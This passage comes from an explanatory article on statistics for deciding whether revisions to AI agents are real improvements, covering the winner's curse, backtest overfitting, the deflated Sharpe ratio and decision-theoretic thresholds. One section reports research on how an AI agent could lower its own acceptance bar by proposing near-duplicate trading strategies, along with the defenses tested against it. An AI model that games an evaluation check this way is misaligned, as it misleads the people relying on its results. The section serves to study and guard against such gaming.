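| Keep-if-better | 23.6 | 46% | 51% |
| Betting test, 5% per revision | 22.4 | 1% | 8% |
| Error budget for the whole run, looser of two versions | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| Gao and colleagues' rule | 24.8 | 3% | 14% |

The two versions of the strict budget accepted three revisions between them in all 60 runs. Keep-if-better finished 1.2 points behind the new rule, so avoiding bad revisions made little difference to the final score. But at some point during the runs, the agent's true score fell below an earlier level by an average of 5 points under keep-if-better, compared with 0.05 points under the new rule. If the agent had been live, customers would have dealt with those worse versions.

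ZayxShawn reached the opposite conclusion about this kind of control. In those experiments, a false-discovery rule missed the one large planted improvement at a strict setting. It also gained only 41 points with 20 test problems, while the simple betting test gained 58. A rule that regains its error allowance by accepting revisions is strictest before the first acceptance. If the developer's first several ideas are useless, the significance level may be too low for a later, real improvement to pass.

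The new rule may have done better mainly because its test is easier to pass. It accepts a revision once the evidence rules out a loss of ten points or more, so its guarantee doesn't cover revisions that have no effect or lose nine points. With enough cases, it would accept many of them. For example, a useless edit that changes the outcome of 15% of cases would typically pass at the 1% level after about 150 pairs. Few such revisions passed in these experiments, where large improvements were available, but most edits to an agent that already works well are probably close to useless.

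All these rules also depend on conditions staying the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that online error control for model updates assumes that all the data come from the same distribution. If conditions change, a revision that passed a valid test in spring may be worse than the old version by winter.

The refund company has little need to control false acceptances across its whole series of tests, because it can finish perhaps two or three tests a year. Running each at the 5% level gives at most 0.15 expected false acceptances a year. A program that tests hundreds of revisions on replayed forecasts has more reason to control the error rate across the series.

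### Small losses that add up

Many teams accept a revision that isn't much worse than the current version if it has another advantage, such as costing less to run. When this is repeated, each new version can be slightly worse than the last, and the losses accumulate. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it happened often under simple approval rules.

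A rising average can hide such losses. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied rules that check each category of task as well as the overall score. Suppose the refund company accepts a revision only if no type of dispute falls more than five points below its rate under the current version. After five revisions, the rate for damaged-goods disputes could have fallen 25 points, even though every revision passed. If the company instead compares each candidate with the original version, or with the best rate each type has reached, the loss can't exceed five points plus measurement error.

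Hamm and Zhang tested this by having a language model edit prompts for a set of reasoning tasks. When the rule checked only the average, one category had a serious loss at some point in 13 of 30 runs, while the average rose. Checking only the final prompt would have missed all of these losses. With either fixed comparison, no run had such a loss. The refund company sees only about five disputes of each type a month, which is too few to measure a five-point loss. It would therefore have to make this check mostly on recorded cases where it can tell which decision was right.

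## Correcting for the number of versions tried

Error budgets and false-discovery rules assume that each revision gets its own test. A developer who can replay recorded cases will often save time by scoring many versions on the same cases and releasing the one that scores best. The winner's curse then grows with the number of versions tried. Analysts in quantitative finance, who use computers to design trading strategies, have worked on this problem for more than 30 years, because anyone with a price history can try thousands of strategies on it.

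A *backtest* is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past prices. Analysts usually score it by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. To get the annual ratio, they multiply the daily ratio by the square root of the number of trading days in a year (about 252). For scale, Gençay calculated in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) that a fund tracking the S&P 500 had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.98 from 2017 to 2021 and 0.67 from 2022 to 2025.

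### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose an analyst backtests N independent strategies on one year of prices, and none of them has any real advantage. Each measured annual Sharpe ratio is then roughly a random draw from the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all N do is

Φ(x)^N ≈ exp(−N × (1 − Φ(x))).

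Let a be the score that one draw in N exceeds on average, and let a + b be the score that one draw in eN exceeds, where e is 2.718. At scores this high, the normal curve's tail shrinks roughly exponentially, so N × (1 − Φ(a + by)) is about e^(−y). The chance that the best score is below a + by is therefore about exp(−e^(−y)). This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is Euler's constant, γ = 0.577. The expected best score is a + γb, which works out to

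K(N) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)).

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula to show how few strategies someone needs to try to find an impressive backtest. The best of 10 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, well above the index fund's. The best of 100 has 2.53, and the best of 1,000 has about 3.3. K(N) is the same quantity as κ in Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse.

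### How much history a search needs

A longer backtest reduces the luck. The ratio calculated from T daily returns has a standard error of about 1/√T when the true ratio is zero. Over y years, T is 252y, and converting to an annual ratio multiplies by √252, so the standard error is 1/√y. Using hourly prices wouldn't reduce it, because only the number of years matters. The best of N worthless strategies therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of K(N)/√y. Setting this equal to a target S and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the *minimum backtest length*:

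y = (K(N)/S)².

For a target ratio of 1, testing 7 variants requires about 2 years of data (1.39²), and testing 45 requires 5 years (2.24²). A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 variants, which require nearly 7 years. Even with 5 years of data, the best of 45 worthless variants has an expected ratio of 1, so it will exceed 1 a little under half the time. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

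They also tried about 8,800 simple monthly trading rules on four years of randomly generated prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which was significant at the 1% level in an ordinary test that ignored the other rules. By the formula, the best of 8,800 independent rules should have reached about 1.9, and the best of 100 should have reached 1.27. The actual ratio was probably lower than 1.9 because most of the rules differed only slightly from one another. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) similarly reports a rule with a ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used to choose it and −0.18 on the prices that followed.

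### Backtests and what happened afterward

Real strategies also do much worse after their backtests. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, took 888 strategies that users had designed on Quantopian, an online platform for building trading algorithms, and compared each one's backtest with its performance on at least six months of later market data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and strategies whose designers had run more backtests fell further short of their backtest results. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio once it went live, and the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more than the simplest.

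Besides selection, competitors copying profitable strategies or changes in the market could have caused the shortfalls. But those causes don't easily explain why the shortfalls grew with the number of backtests.

A language model that proposes strategies can produce the same kind of failure. In *Hard to Fool* (2026), Henry Zhang describes a model that, on its thirteenth run, proposed a rule for selling options on a technology-stock fund. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 over 221 trades in the discovery period, then passed a check on 43 later trades with a ratio of 3.34. On a final set of 72 trades, which Zhang's system allows a candidate to use only once, the ratio was 0.26.

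### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and unusually shaped returns. The calculation starts with the *probabilistic Sharpe ratio*, which measures how confidently the data show that a strategy's true ratio exceeds some benchmark S*:

PSR(S*) = Φ( (Ŝ − S*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × Ŝ + (kurt − 1) × Ŝ²/4) ).

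Here Ŝ is the measured ratio per period (not per year) and T is the number of periods. Skewness is negative when extreme losses are more common than extreme gains, and kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis increase the denominator, so they lower the confidence.

*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) describes a fund with 24 monthly returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458, or 1.59 annualized. If the fund's returns were normally distributed, the confidence that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be 98.2%. With its actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, the confidence is 91.3%.

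To correct for selection, the analyst replaces the benchmark of zero with the best score that luck would be expected to produce:

S₀ = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the measured ratios across all N strategies tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio is PSR(S₀). Suppose the fund's manager had chosen this strategy from ten, whose monthly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.2. Then S₀ is 0.2 × 1.57 = 0.31, and the confidence falls from 91% to 66%. If the manager had tried only one strategy, chosen in advance, there would be no deduction at all.

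Gençay applied this to an AI agent that proposed 100 trading strategies, of which 99 were valid. The log held 102 trials, including reference strategies. On prices from 2017 to 2021, the agent's best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. But with a threshold of 1.21 after 102 trials, its deflated ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks.

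The correction deals only with selection. Gençay also deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns. It passed the test with a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the maximum. Replays of an agent therefore still need the usual precautions against leakage.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach checks whether choosing the best version on some of the data picks a good version for the rest. Setting aside one test period would do this, but Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, argue that a single test period is unreliable in small samples. They cite advice against the practice with fewer than 1,000 observations, which the refund company would need more than four years to collect. Their alternative uses every part of the data for both purposes. fynance's *pbo*, a software function that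 carries out the procedure, works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per period and one column per version tried, including the versions that were dropped.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, such as 16.
3. Assign half of the blocks to selection and the other half to testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure goes through all of them.
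4. For each way, find the version with the best score in the selection half. Then find its rank among all versions in the test half, and divide by N + 1. The result, ω, is close to 1 if the version ranks best and close to 0 if it ranks worst.
5. Calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the version ranks below the median.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative. If no version is really better than another, it should be around 50%, because the version that does best on one half of the data is as likely to do badly as to do well on the other. A much lower figure means the chosen version usually does well on data that wasn't used to choose it.

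In one of Gençay's tests, on exchange-traded funds, the probability was 80%, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy did fall from 0.37 to −0.23 in the later period. But for the strategy with a ratio of 1.69, the probability was only 1%. Most of the agent's other strategies lost money, so this one kept its high rank even when it stopped earning much. The procedure measures whether the selection was informative, not whether the winner is any good. A developer who uses it on an agent should include the incumbent as one of the columns, because otherwise a set of harmful edits could look fine.

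The table also requires every version's result on every case, which the refund company can get only by replaying the cases. Twenty cases are too few to divide usefully, but with 100 or more replayed cases, the procedure takes a few lines of code.

### The best of 15 scaffolds

The expected maximum applies directly to success rates. Suppose the refund company tries 15 versions of its scaffold, each on its own 20 disputes, and all 15 have a true rate of 60%. The standard error of each score is 11 points, so the best score should be about

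0.60 + 1.74 × 0.11 = 0.79.

An exact calculation with whole numbers of wins gives 78%. A developer who saw only the winning version would think the agent had improved by almost 20 points.

| Versions tried, all truly 60% | Expected best score, 20 outcomes each | Expected best score, 80 outcomes each | Chance that at least one wins 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 66% | 63% | 10% |
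| 5 | 72% | 66% | 23% |
| 15 | 78% | 69% | 54% |
| 50 | 83% | 72% | 93% |

The last column shows what happens to the company's test of 16 wins in 20. If the company tries 15 equally good versions, at least one will pass more than half the time. If one version has probability p of reaching k wins by luck, the probability that at least one of N independent versions does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 15 versions, that probability is 21% at 17 wins and about 5% at 18, so the winner needs 18 wins instead of 16. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015) does much the same for trading strategies. It converts a Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error, and raises the passing mark as the number of tests grows.

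Even a version with a true win rate of 80%, which would be a very large improvement, would reach the higher mark of 18 wins in 20 disputes only 21% of the time. Trying 15 ideas on 20 cases each is therefore a poor way to find a good one, unless the company then tests the winner on new cases. The winner's score on those new cases needs no correction for the number of versions tried.

### Counting versions that resemble each other

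The 15 versions would usually be edits of the same scaffold, run on the same recorded cases. Their scores then rise and fall together, so the best one has less room to stand out. If two versions with a 60% success rate disagree on 15% of cases, the correlation between their outcomes is ρ = 1 − 0.15/0.48, or 0.69. When every pair of versions has the same correlation, the expected lead of the best one is

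√(1 − ρ) × K(N) × standard error.

For 15 versions this is 0.56 × 1.74 × 11, or about 11 points instead of 19. The best of four independent versions would have about the same lead.

Other ways to calculate an *effective number of trials* give different answers. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in a set of results. Another common formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which also gives the effective sample size of clustered cases. For these 15 versions it gives only 1.4. That is the right number for judging the precision of their average score, but it greatly understates how far the luckiest version can get ahead.

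With simulation, the developer doesn't have to choose a formula. For each recorded case, the developer randomly shuffles the 15 results among the versions, then recalculates every version's score and notes the best. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often luck alone produces a best score as high as the real one. Shuffling within each case accounts for some cases being easy for every version. The test is somewhat too strict if a few versions are near copies of each other.

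### Abandoned ideas and an optimizer's hidden attempts

A version counts as a trial if the developer saw a result for it and would have kept it had the result been good. That includes a prompt the developer discarded after it scored poorly on the recorded cases, or stopped testing halfway through, but not an idea that someone rejected in a meeting.

The number of versions to correct for depends on how the developer uses repeated runs. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, each combination run five times. Picking the best five-run average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60. They also want the log to include revisions made after looking at results and the decision to stop searching.

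People forget what they tried, so software should keep the trial log. In Gençay's system, every strategy has to pass through one evaluation program, which records it. Henry Zhang's system counts proposals and trials separately. An invalid proposal goes into the log but doesn't use up a trial, and the system rejects near-duplicates without testing them.

An optimizer may report only its final prompt or a short list of accepted edits, but the developer needs the number of versions it scored. In Hu and Tang's loops, which ran 20 rounds with four candidates each, that number was 80. If the optimizer doesn't report it, the developer can work out an upper limit from the number of test runs billed. For example, 1,600 runs on 20 cases can't have tested more than 80 versions on every case. An optimizer that drops bad candidates after a few cases will have tried more versions than that, but few of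 the extra ones could have been selected. The developer should also count the versions tried in other sessions that used the same cases, including sessions that failed.

An approximate count of versions is enough, because K(N) grows slowly. With 20 outcomes per version, counting 15 independent versions as 30 changes the expected best score by about 3 points. Treating the best of 15 as the only version tried causes an error of almost 20 points.

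### When the search can lower its own bar

In finance, these corrections usually come after a search has ended. Gençay's *Can a search hold its own bar?* (November 2026) moves the correction into the search. An AI agent proposes a trading strategy, backtests it and revises it. The system accepts a candidate only if it beats the best so far and its Sharpe ratio exceeds a bar of √V × K(N), calculated from all the search's trials up to that point. At the end, the system checks the winner again against the final bar.

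An agent can lower the bar by trying more strategies, even though the bar was meant to rise as the search goes on. Adding a strategy with an average score raises the count N, which increases K(N) by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). It also reduces the measured spread of the scores, √V, by a fraction of about 1/(2N). Once there are more than a few trials, the reduction in √V outweighs the increase in K(N), so the bar falls. For example, if 30 strategies with exactly average scores are added to a log of 30, √V falls by 30% and K(N) rises by 13%, which lowers the bar by about a fifth. An agent could therefore help its favorite strategy pass by proposing unremarkable variations of strategies it has already tried.

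Gençay tested this by adding 30 near-average variations to 12 recorded searches, and the bar fell by a median of 0.18. One defense, setting a minimum for V from earlier searches, cut the fall to 0.05. The other, a bar that can never go down, held in every case. There was only slight evidence that an agent would exploit the weakness unprompted. In three searches per condition, 69% of the agent's proposals were near-duplicates when it could see a bar that could fall, compared with 65% when it couldn't see the bar.

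Of 37 searches with the bar in place, 36 ended with no strategy good enough to certify. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the later period, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Every other strategy in the study also had an interval that included zero. The bar stopped the system from recommending strategies that nobody could show to be profitable. Gençay didn't plant any good strategies, so we don't know whether the bar would have stopped those too. The intervals typically extended 0.9 on either side, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

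A search could also stop early. Gençay tried ending a search once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The search then stopped after 8 or 9 trials instead of about 100, and cost 10 cents instead of $1.80. The result was the same, as you'd expect if there was nothing to find. In *Sharper Sharpe Ratio?*, LeCompte summarizes a different stopping rule from Bailey and López de Prado, which is to test about 37% of the possible variants and then continue until one beats all of those. This limits the number of trials, but the variant it picks can still be the luckiest one.

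The hundred trials in a full search were also less varied than they looked. They amounted to only 6 to 8 independent strategies by a measure based on principal components, and to between 10 and 32 by Kish's formula. Gençay decided against using the smaller number to set the threshold because an agent could lower that number, too, by proposing near-copies. The earlier strategy with a ratio of 1.69 suggests another reason for caution. If the threshold had been based on 7 trials instead of 102, it would have been about 0.66, and the strategy would have passed with a deflated ratio of roughly 0.99. It then earned almost nothing in the next four years, so in this one case overcounting the trials would have done less harm than undercounting them.

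For success rates, a developer can set a minimum spread without data from earlier searches. Even if every version has a true success rate of 60%, scores based on 20 outcomes each have a standard error of 11 points. The developer can therefore assume a spread of at least 11 points for versions tested on separate cases, even if the measured scores are closer together.

### What trading researchers report

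Few researchers who test AI trading agents make any of these corrections. In November 2026, Henry Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* examined 91 papers, 75 of which included a trading test. Only 7 of the 75 reported a result adjusted for the number of versions tried. Another 23 gave a number of trials, but 13 of those counted repeat runs of a single configuration, which measure the agent's randomness and not how many versions the researchers tried. The papers came from one curated collection, and language models classified them. A second model reclassified 18 of the papers without seeing the first results, and the two agreed on 89% of the judgments about trials.

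The median test period was 12 months. With one year of data, the best of four worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1. Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0, which is about what the best of 25 worthless strategies would show after a year. Without knowing how many strategies the researchers tried, a reader can't tell whether those results were luck.

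Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected for the number of versions tried. They chose the studies to cover different designs, not to be a representative sample. One of them, FinMem, chose the attitude to risk that gave its agent the highest return in the test period itself. It also repeated its runs five times and reported a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting after seeing those returns.

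### Where finance is a poor guide

Developers can sometimes get more data by replaying past cases, whereas a trading analyst can't obtain another 50 years of prices. A forecasting agent can answer 500 resolved questions as easily as 20, as long as the answers haven't leaked. With 500 independent cases per version, the best of 15 equally good versions leads by about 4 points by chance, compared with 19 points with 20 cases. Running more cases is therefore usually better for a forecasting agent than requiring a larger lead before adopting a version. The refund agent benefits less because its past cases are harder to replay.

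Binary outcomes are also easier to handle, because the success rate and the number of cases determine the standard error. The developer doesn't need to estimate skewness or kurtosis, and can calculate exact probabilities for small samples. But success rates can't exceed 100%, so an agent at 95% can't show a 20-point gain however many versions the developer tries, and many versions may tie at 20 wins out of 20. A trading agent's outcomes are sums of money with occasional large losses, so the methods from finance apply with little change.

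A trading strategy has to beat zero or an index fund, but a revised scaffold has to beat an incumbent that already works, which most later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments failed to do. If the typical candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the best of 15 will score about 74% by luck, rather than the 79% expected if all the candidates were as good as the incumbent. A bar based on that assumption is then stricter than necessary.

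Finally, a profitable trading strategy can stop working because other traders discover it, but a fix that lets the refund agent read a new date format doesn't stop working when other developers find it. A developer who finds a specific fault and confirms that the edit removes it has evidence that doesn't depend on the edit outscoring other versions, so the number of other edits tried that month matters much less.

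## Deciding when the evidence stays inconclusive

At 20 outcomes a month, most comparisons end without a significant result, but the company still has to choose a version to run. Companies usually keep the incumbent, which means they reject most real improvements. With 20 outcomes per version, a ten-point improvement reaches significance only about 10% of the time, whereas the keep-if-better rule accepts it 69% of the time.

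The strict rule also guards against an error that may do very little harm. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) points out that if two versions are equally good, the company earns the same whichever one it runs, so a false positive does no harm unless switching is expensive. Suppose half of a developer's revisions add ten points and the rest have no effect. Keeping every revision that scores better than the current version then gains about 3.5 points per revision tested, while requiring significance at the 5% level gains about half a point.

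In the earlier mix, one revision in ten adds ten points and three in ten subtract ten. The gains and losses from the keep-if-better rule then nearly cancel, and the strict test also gains almost nothing. The value of a strict test therefore depends on what the developer's revisions are usually like, which a significance test does not take into account.

### Choosing by expected value

Suppose the company tries two new prompts on 20 disputes each, and one wins 12 while the other wins 14. The difference is far from significant, but it still makes sense to choose the prompt that won 14. Decision theory treats a revision in the same way. The company combines what it believed beforehand with the new outcomes and runs the version with the higher expected success rate, whether or not the difference is significant at the 5% level.

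Large technology companies have applied this idea to A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) found that the best p-value cutoff for a group of tests at Netflix was closer to 50% than to 5%. In one of the paper's simulations, the 5% cutoff lost nearly 80% of the available gain. The 5% cutoff would be best only if Netflix weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains, or if each change required roughly a year's work by several engineers. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues, 2021) also found the 5% cutoff far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain.

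A small company can't simply copy Netflix's cutoff, because the right one depends on how noisy the test is. Suppose the true effects of a developer's revisions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The company measures a gain of x, with an independent error whose standard deviation is e. Weighting the prior and the measurement by their precision (1 divided by the variance) gives the expected true effect:

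(μ/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²) = (e²μ + s²x) / (s² + e²).

This is positive, and the company should accept the revision, when

x > −μe²/s².

Suppose the average revision lowers the refund agent's success rate by 2 points (μ = −2), with a spread of 3 points (s = 3). If both versions handle the same 20 cases and disagree on 15% of them, e is 8.7 points. The bar is then 2 × 8.7²/3², or about 17 points. Gains over 20 cases come in steps of 5 points, so the candidate has to succeed on at least four more cases than the incumbent. That is a measured gain of 20 points, but the expected true gain is only about 0.3 points.

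| Average true effect (μ) | Spread (s) | Bar with 20 paired cases | Bar with 80 paired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 15 points | 4 points |
| −2 | 3 | 17 points | 4 points |
| −2 | 10 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 3 | −17 points | −4 points |

In the last row, where revisions are good on average, the company should instead accept a revision unless it does at least 17 points worse than the incumbent. Hu and Tang give the same formula for automatic loops and note that keep-if-better is the best rule only when μ is zero.

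By coincidence, a two-sided test at the 5% level also requires 17 points here (1.96 × 8.7), so for small, mostly harmful edits the conventional test gives the right answer. Netflix gets a looser cutoff from the same formula because its example test has 5 million users, which makes e small compared with s.

The formula also shows when a test is hardly worth running. With μ = −2 and s = 3, testing a revision on 20 cases and applying the best bar gains an average of 0.01 points, while keep-if-better loses 0.4 points. With the same μ but s = 10, the best bar gains about 2 points. A developer with 20 outcomes is therefore better off testing bold revisions that differ a good deal from one another than testing changes in wording.

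Real effects may not follow a normal distribution. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were catastrophic, so a developer should check for such rewrites in a replay before applying the formula. In their experiments, thresholds of this kind improved single decisions but did not beat keep-if-better over whole runs.

### Where the prior can come from

The company's own trial log, including the revisions it dropped, is the obvious source for estimating μ and s². The average measured effect estimates μ. The variance of the measured effects is s² + e², so subtracting e² leaves an estimate of s².

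A small company's log is too noisy to estimate μ and s² reliably. With 12 past revisions, each tested on 20 paired cases, the estimate of μ has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the company can't tell whether μ is −2 or +2. If s² is really 9, its estimate has a standard error of about 36. Feit and Berman estimated their prior for websites from 2,101 earlier tests, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide for firms with records on that scale.

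A company whose cases suit replay can build a better record by scoring a dozen or more old revisions on several hundred recorded cases each. Hu and Tang did something similar in separate pilot runs. But a small pilot can mislead. Their prior for arithmetic came from a single run, and the threshold based on it did significantly worse than keep-if-better.

A company with no records could choose the rule that limits its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its result and that of the better choice. Sudijono and colleagues show that this means keeping any change with a positive measured gain, which is the keep-if-better rule. That's reasonable for a new agent with obvious faults. For an agent that already works well, a slightly negative μ is probably a better guess, because there is evidence that most later rewrites do harm.

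Teams can also skip the prior and compare acceptance rules by their past results. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this with 123 Netflix tests in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They divided the users in each test into groups, applied a rule to all but one group, and measured the chosen version's effect on the group left out, which avoids the winner's curse. One new rule would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%. The p-value for this increase was between 0.07 and 0.09, but Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the cost modest.

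### Costs, reversals and unequal harms

If switching has a cost c, expressed in points of success rate, the expected true effect has to exceed c instead of zero. The bar becomes

x > c + (c − μ)e²/s².

Suppose a won dispute is worth $100, the company expects to use the revision for 480 disputes, and releasing it costs $480 in staff time. One percentage point over those disputes is 4.8 wins, or $480, so c is 1 point. With μ = −2, s = 3 and 20 paired cases, the bar rises from 17 to 26 points. c should also include the scaffold's added complexity, since every added rule makes later changes harder. If a revision makes the agent cheaper to run, c can be negative, and the company may accept a small expected loss of accuracy.

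A change is less risky to accept if it can be reversed, but only if someone notices that it was bad. At 20 outcomes a month, the charts described earlier take about half a year to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. The company should decide at release when it will compare the versions again, and keep the previous version ready to run. A revision that deletes the agent's memory or promises customers a more generous policy is hard to undo, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

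Success rates also hide differences in harm. Suppose a wrong payment costs $5,000 and a won dispute is worth $100. A revision that adds 5 points to the success rate gains $5 per dispute, but it loses that $5 if it also causes one more wrong payment per thousand disputes. Twenty outcomes, or even 200, are too few to detect that increase, so the company has to control the risk with a gate or a replay.

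*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) found that the 5% significance threshold may be too conservative for some tests at eBay, but suggests that it has survived partly because teams keep testing variants of an idea until one passes. A developer who does this needs a stricter threshold, or a correction for the number of versions tried.

The other argument is that a team may build later work on a false success. Sudijono and colleagues answer that a company can release changes based on expected value but demand stronger evidence before drawing lessons from them. For an agent, that would mean keeping a promising prompt without recording in its memory that the prompt works. Sudijono and colleagues also say that nobody has properly studied how much false successes harm later innovation. The harm could be considerable, judging by the agents that built 60% of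 their follow-up experiments on improvements that weren't real.

### How long to test before choosing

Every case in a test has a cost, because one of the two versions is worse and some customers get it. Feit and Berman's *test-and-roll* design balances this cost against the value of a better choice. The company assigns n cases at random to each version, then gives all remaining cases to the version with the higher expected result. If N is the total number of cases, and k is the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of versions' true rates, the most profitable test size is

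n = √(Nk/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4.

In their website example, 100,000 people will visit a page, the average click rate is 68%, and pages' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The formula gives 2,284 visitors per version, while a conventional test for a 1.4-point difference needs 18,468. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, but it produces 476 more clicks overall because fewer visitors see the worse page during the test. Its mistakes usually lose few clicks, since it seldom picks the worse page when the difference is large.

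Suppose the refund company has two untried scaffolds and will use one of them for a year, or 240 disputes. If scaffolds' true rates typically vary by 5 points, k is 0.24/0.05² = 96, and n is about 33 disputes per scaffold. The company tests both for a little over three months, then picks the one with more wins. It will pick the worse one about a third of the time, and over the year it can expect only 2.5 more wins than from choosing at random. But a conventional test for a ten-point gain would need 700 disputes, nearly three times as many as the company has in a year.

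The formula assumes that the company knows how many cases are coming, that conditions stay the same, that every test outcome arrives before the decision, and that switching is free. It also assumes that both versions are equally promising before the test, which is seldom true of an incumbent and a candidate. Feit and Berman's method can also handle unequal priors. The version whose rate is less certain, usually the candidate, then gets more of the test cases, and the company chooses the version with the higher expected value, which may not be the one that scored better in the test.

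### Many small tests or a few large ones

A team with many ideas also has to decide how to divide its cases among them. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best division depends on how common very large effects are. If the chance that an idea's effect exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, a lower α means that very large effects are more common.

A small test can only identify effects several standard errors above zero, a cutoff proportional to 1/√n. The total value of the effects above a cutoff y is proportional to y^(1−α), so the value of a small test grows as n^((α−1)/2). Splitting a large test into smaller ones therefore increases the total value if α is below 3 and reduces it if α is above 3. For example, four tests of a quarter the size are together worth twice as much as the large test if α is 2, because value grows as √n, but only a quarter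 as much if α is 5, because value grows as n².

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Azevedo and colleagues applied this to 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users per test. For the main measure of search success, they estimated α at 1.15. They calculated that a test with 1 million users would be about 75% as valuable as one with 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18%. Smaller tests still need a stricter threshold, because only an extreme result outweighs the expectation that a typical idea does slight harm.

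This argument depends on four assumptions: running tests takes no resources, the extra ideas are as good as the current ones, the gains from different changes add up, and the firm cares only about the average result. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to smaller or newer products. Even a "small" test at Bing has a million users, while the refund agent has 20 cases a month and can gain at most 40 points. The gains from competing rewrites of one prompt also don't add up, because the agent can use only one of them. Sudijono and colleagues found that a firm should test far fewer ideas when it can adopt only one.

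Screening for large effects is still useful to the company. If fixing a broken tool would raise the agent's success rate to 90%, the fixed agent has a 96% chance of winning at least 16 of its next 20 disputes. The company can therefore use short tests to look for faults that large, and quickly give up on changes whose results don't stand out.

### Shifting cases toward the better version

A *bandit* method tests versions while they are in use. Thompson sampling, a common form, assigns each new case to a version with a probability equal to the current probability that the version is best. In the earlier example, where the incumbent won 12 of 20 disputes and the candidate won 14 of 20, the candidate would get about 15 of the next 20 with uniform priors, or about 12 with the more realistic prior.

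In Feit and Berman's website example, Thompson sampling produced only 136 more clicks than test-and-roll, out of about 69,500. Its advantage was larger when there were more versions to test, because it can stop sending visitors to several bad ones early and can recover from a misleading start. Feit and Berman consider test-and-roll reasonable when a company wants a simple process with a clear decision date.

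For live agents, late outcomes remove much of the bandit's advantage. If disputes take two months to settle, the company assigns 40 more cases before it learns anything from the first one.

Changing the shares also makes comparisons easy to misread. Suppose two equally good versions each get 10 disputes in March, and both win 50%. In April the candidate gets 15 and the incumbent 5, and the disputes are easier, so both win 70%. Pooling the two months gives the candidate 62% and the incumbent 57%, although they were equal in each month. The company has to compare versions within each month and keep giving the weaker one some cases. A forecasting agent doesn't need a bandit, because both versions can forecast every question in a shadow run.

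### How models split a noisy budget

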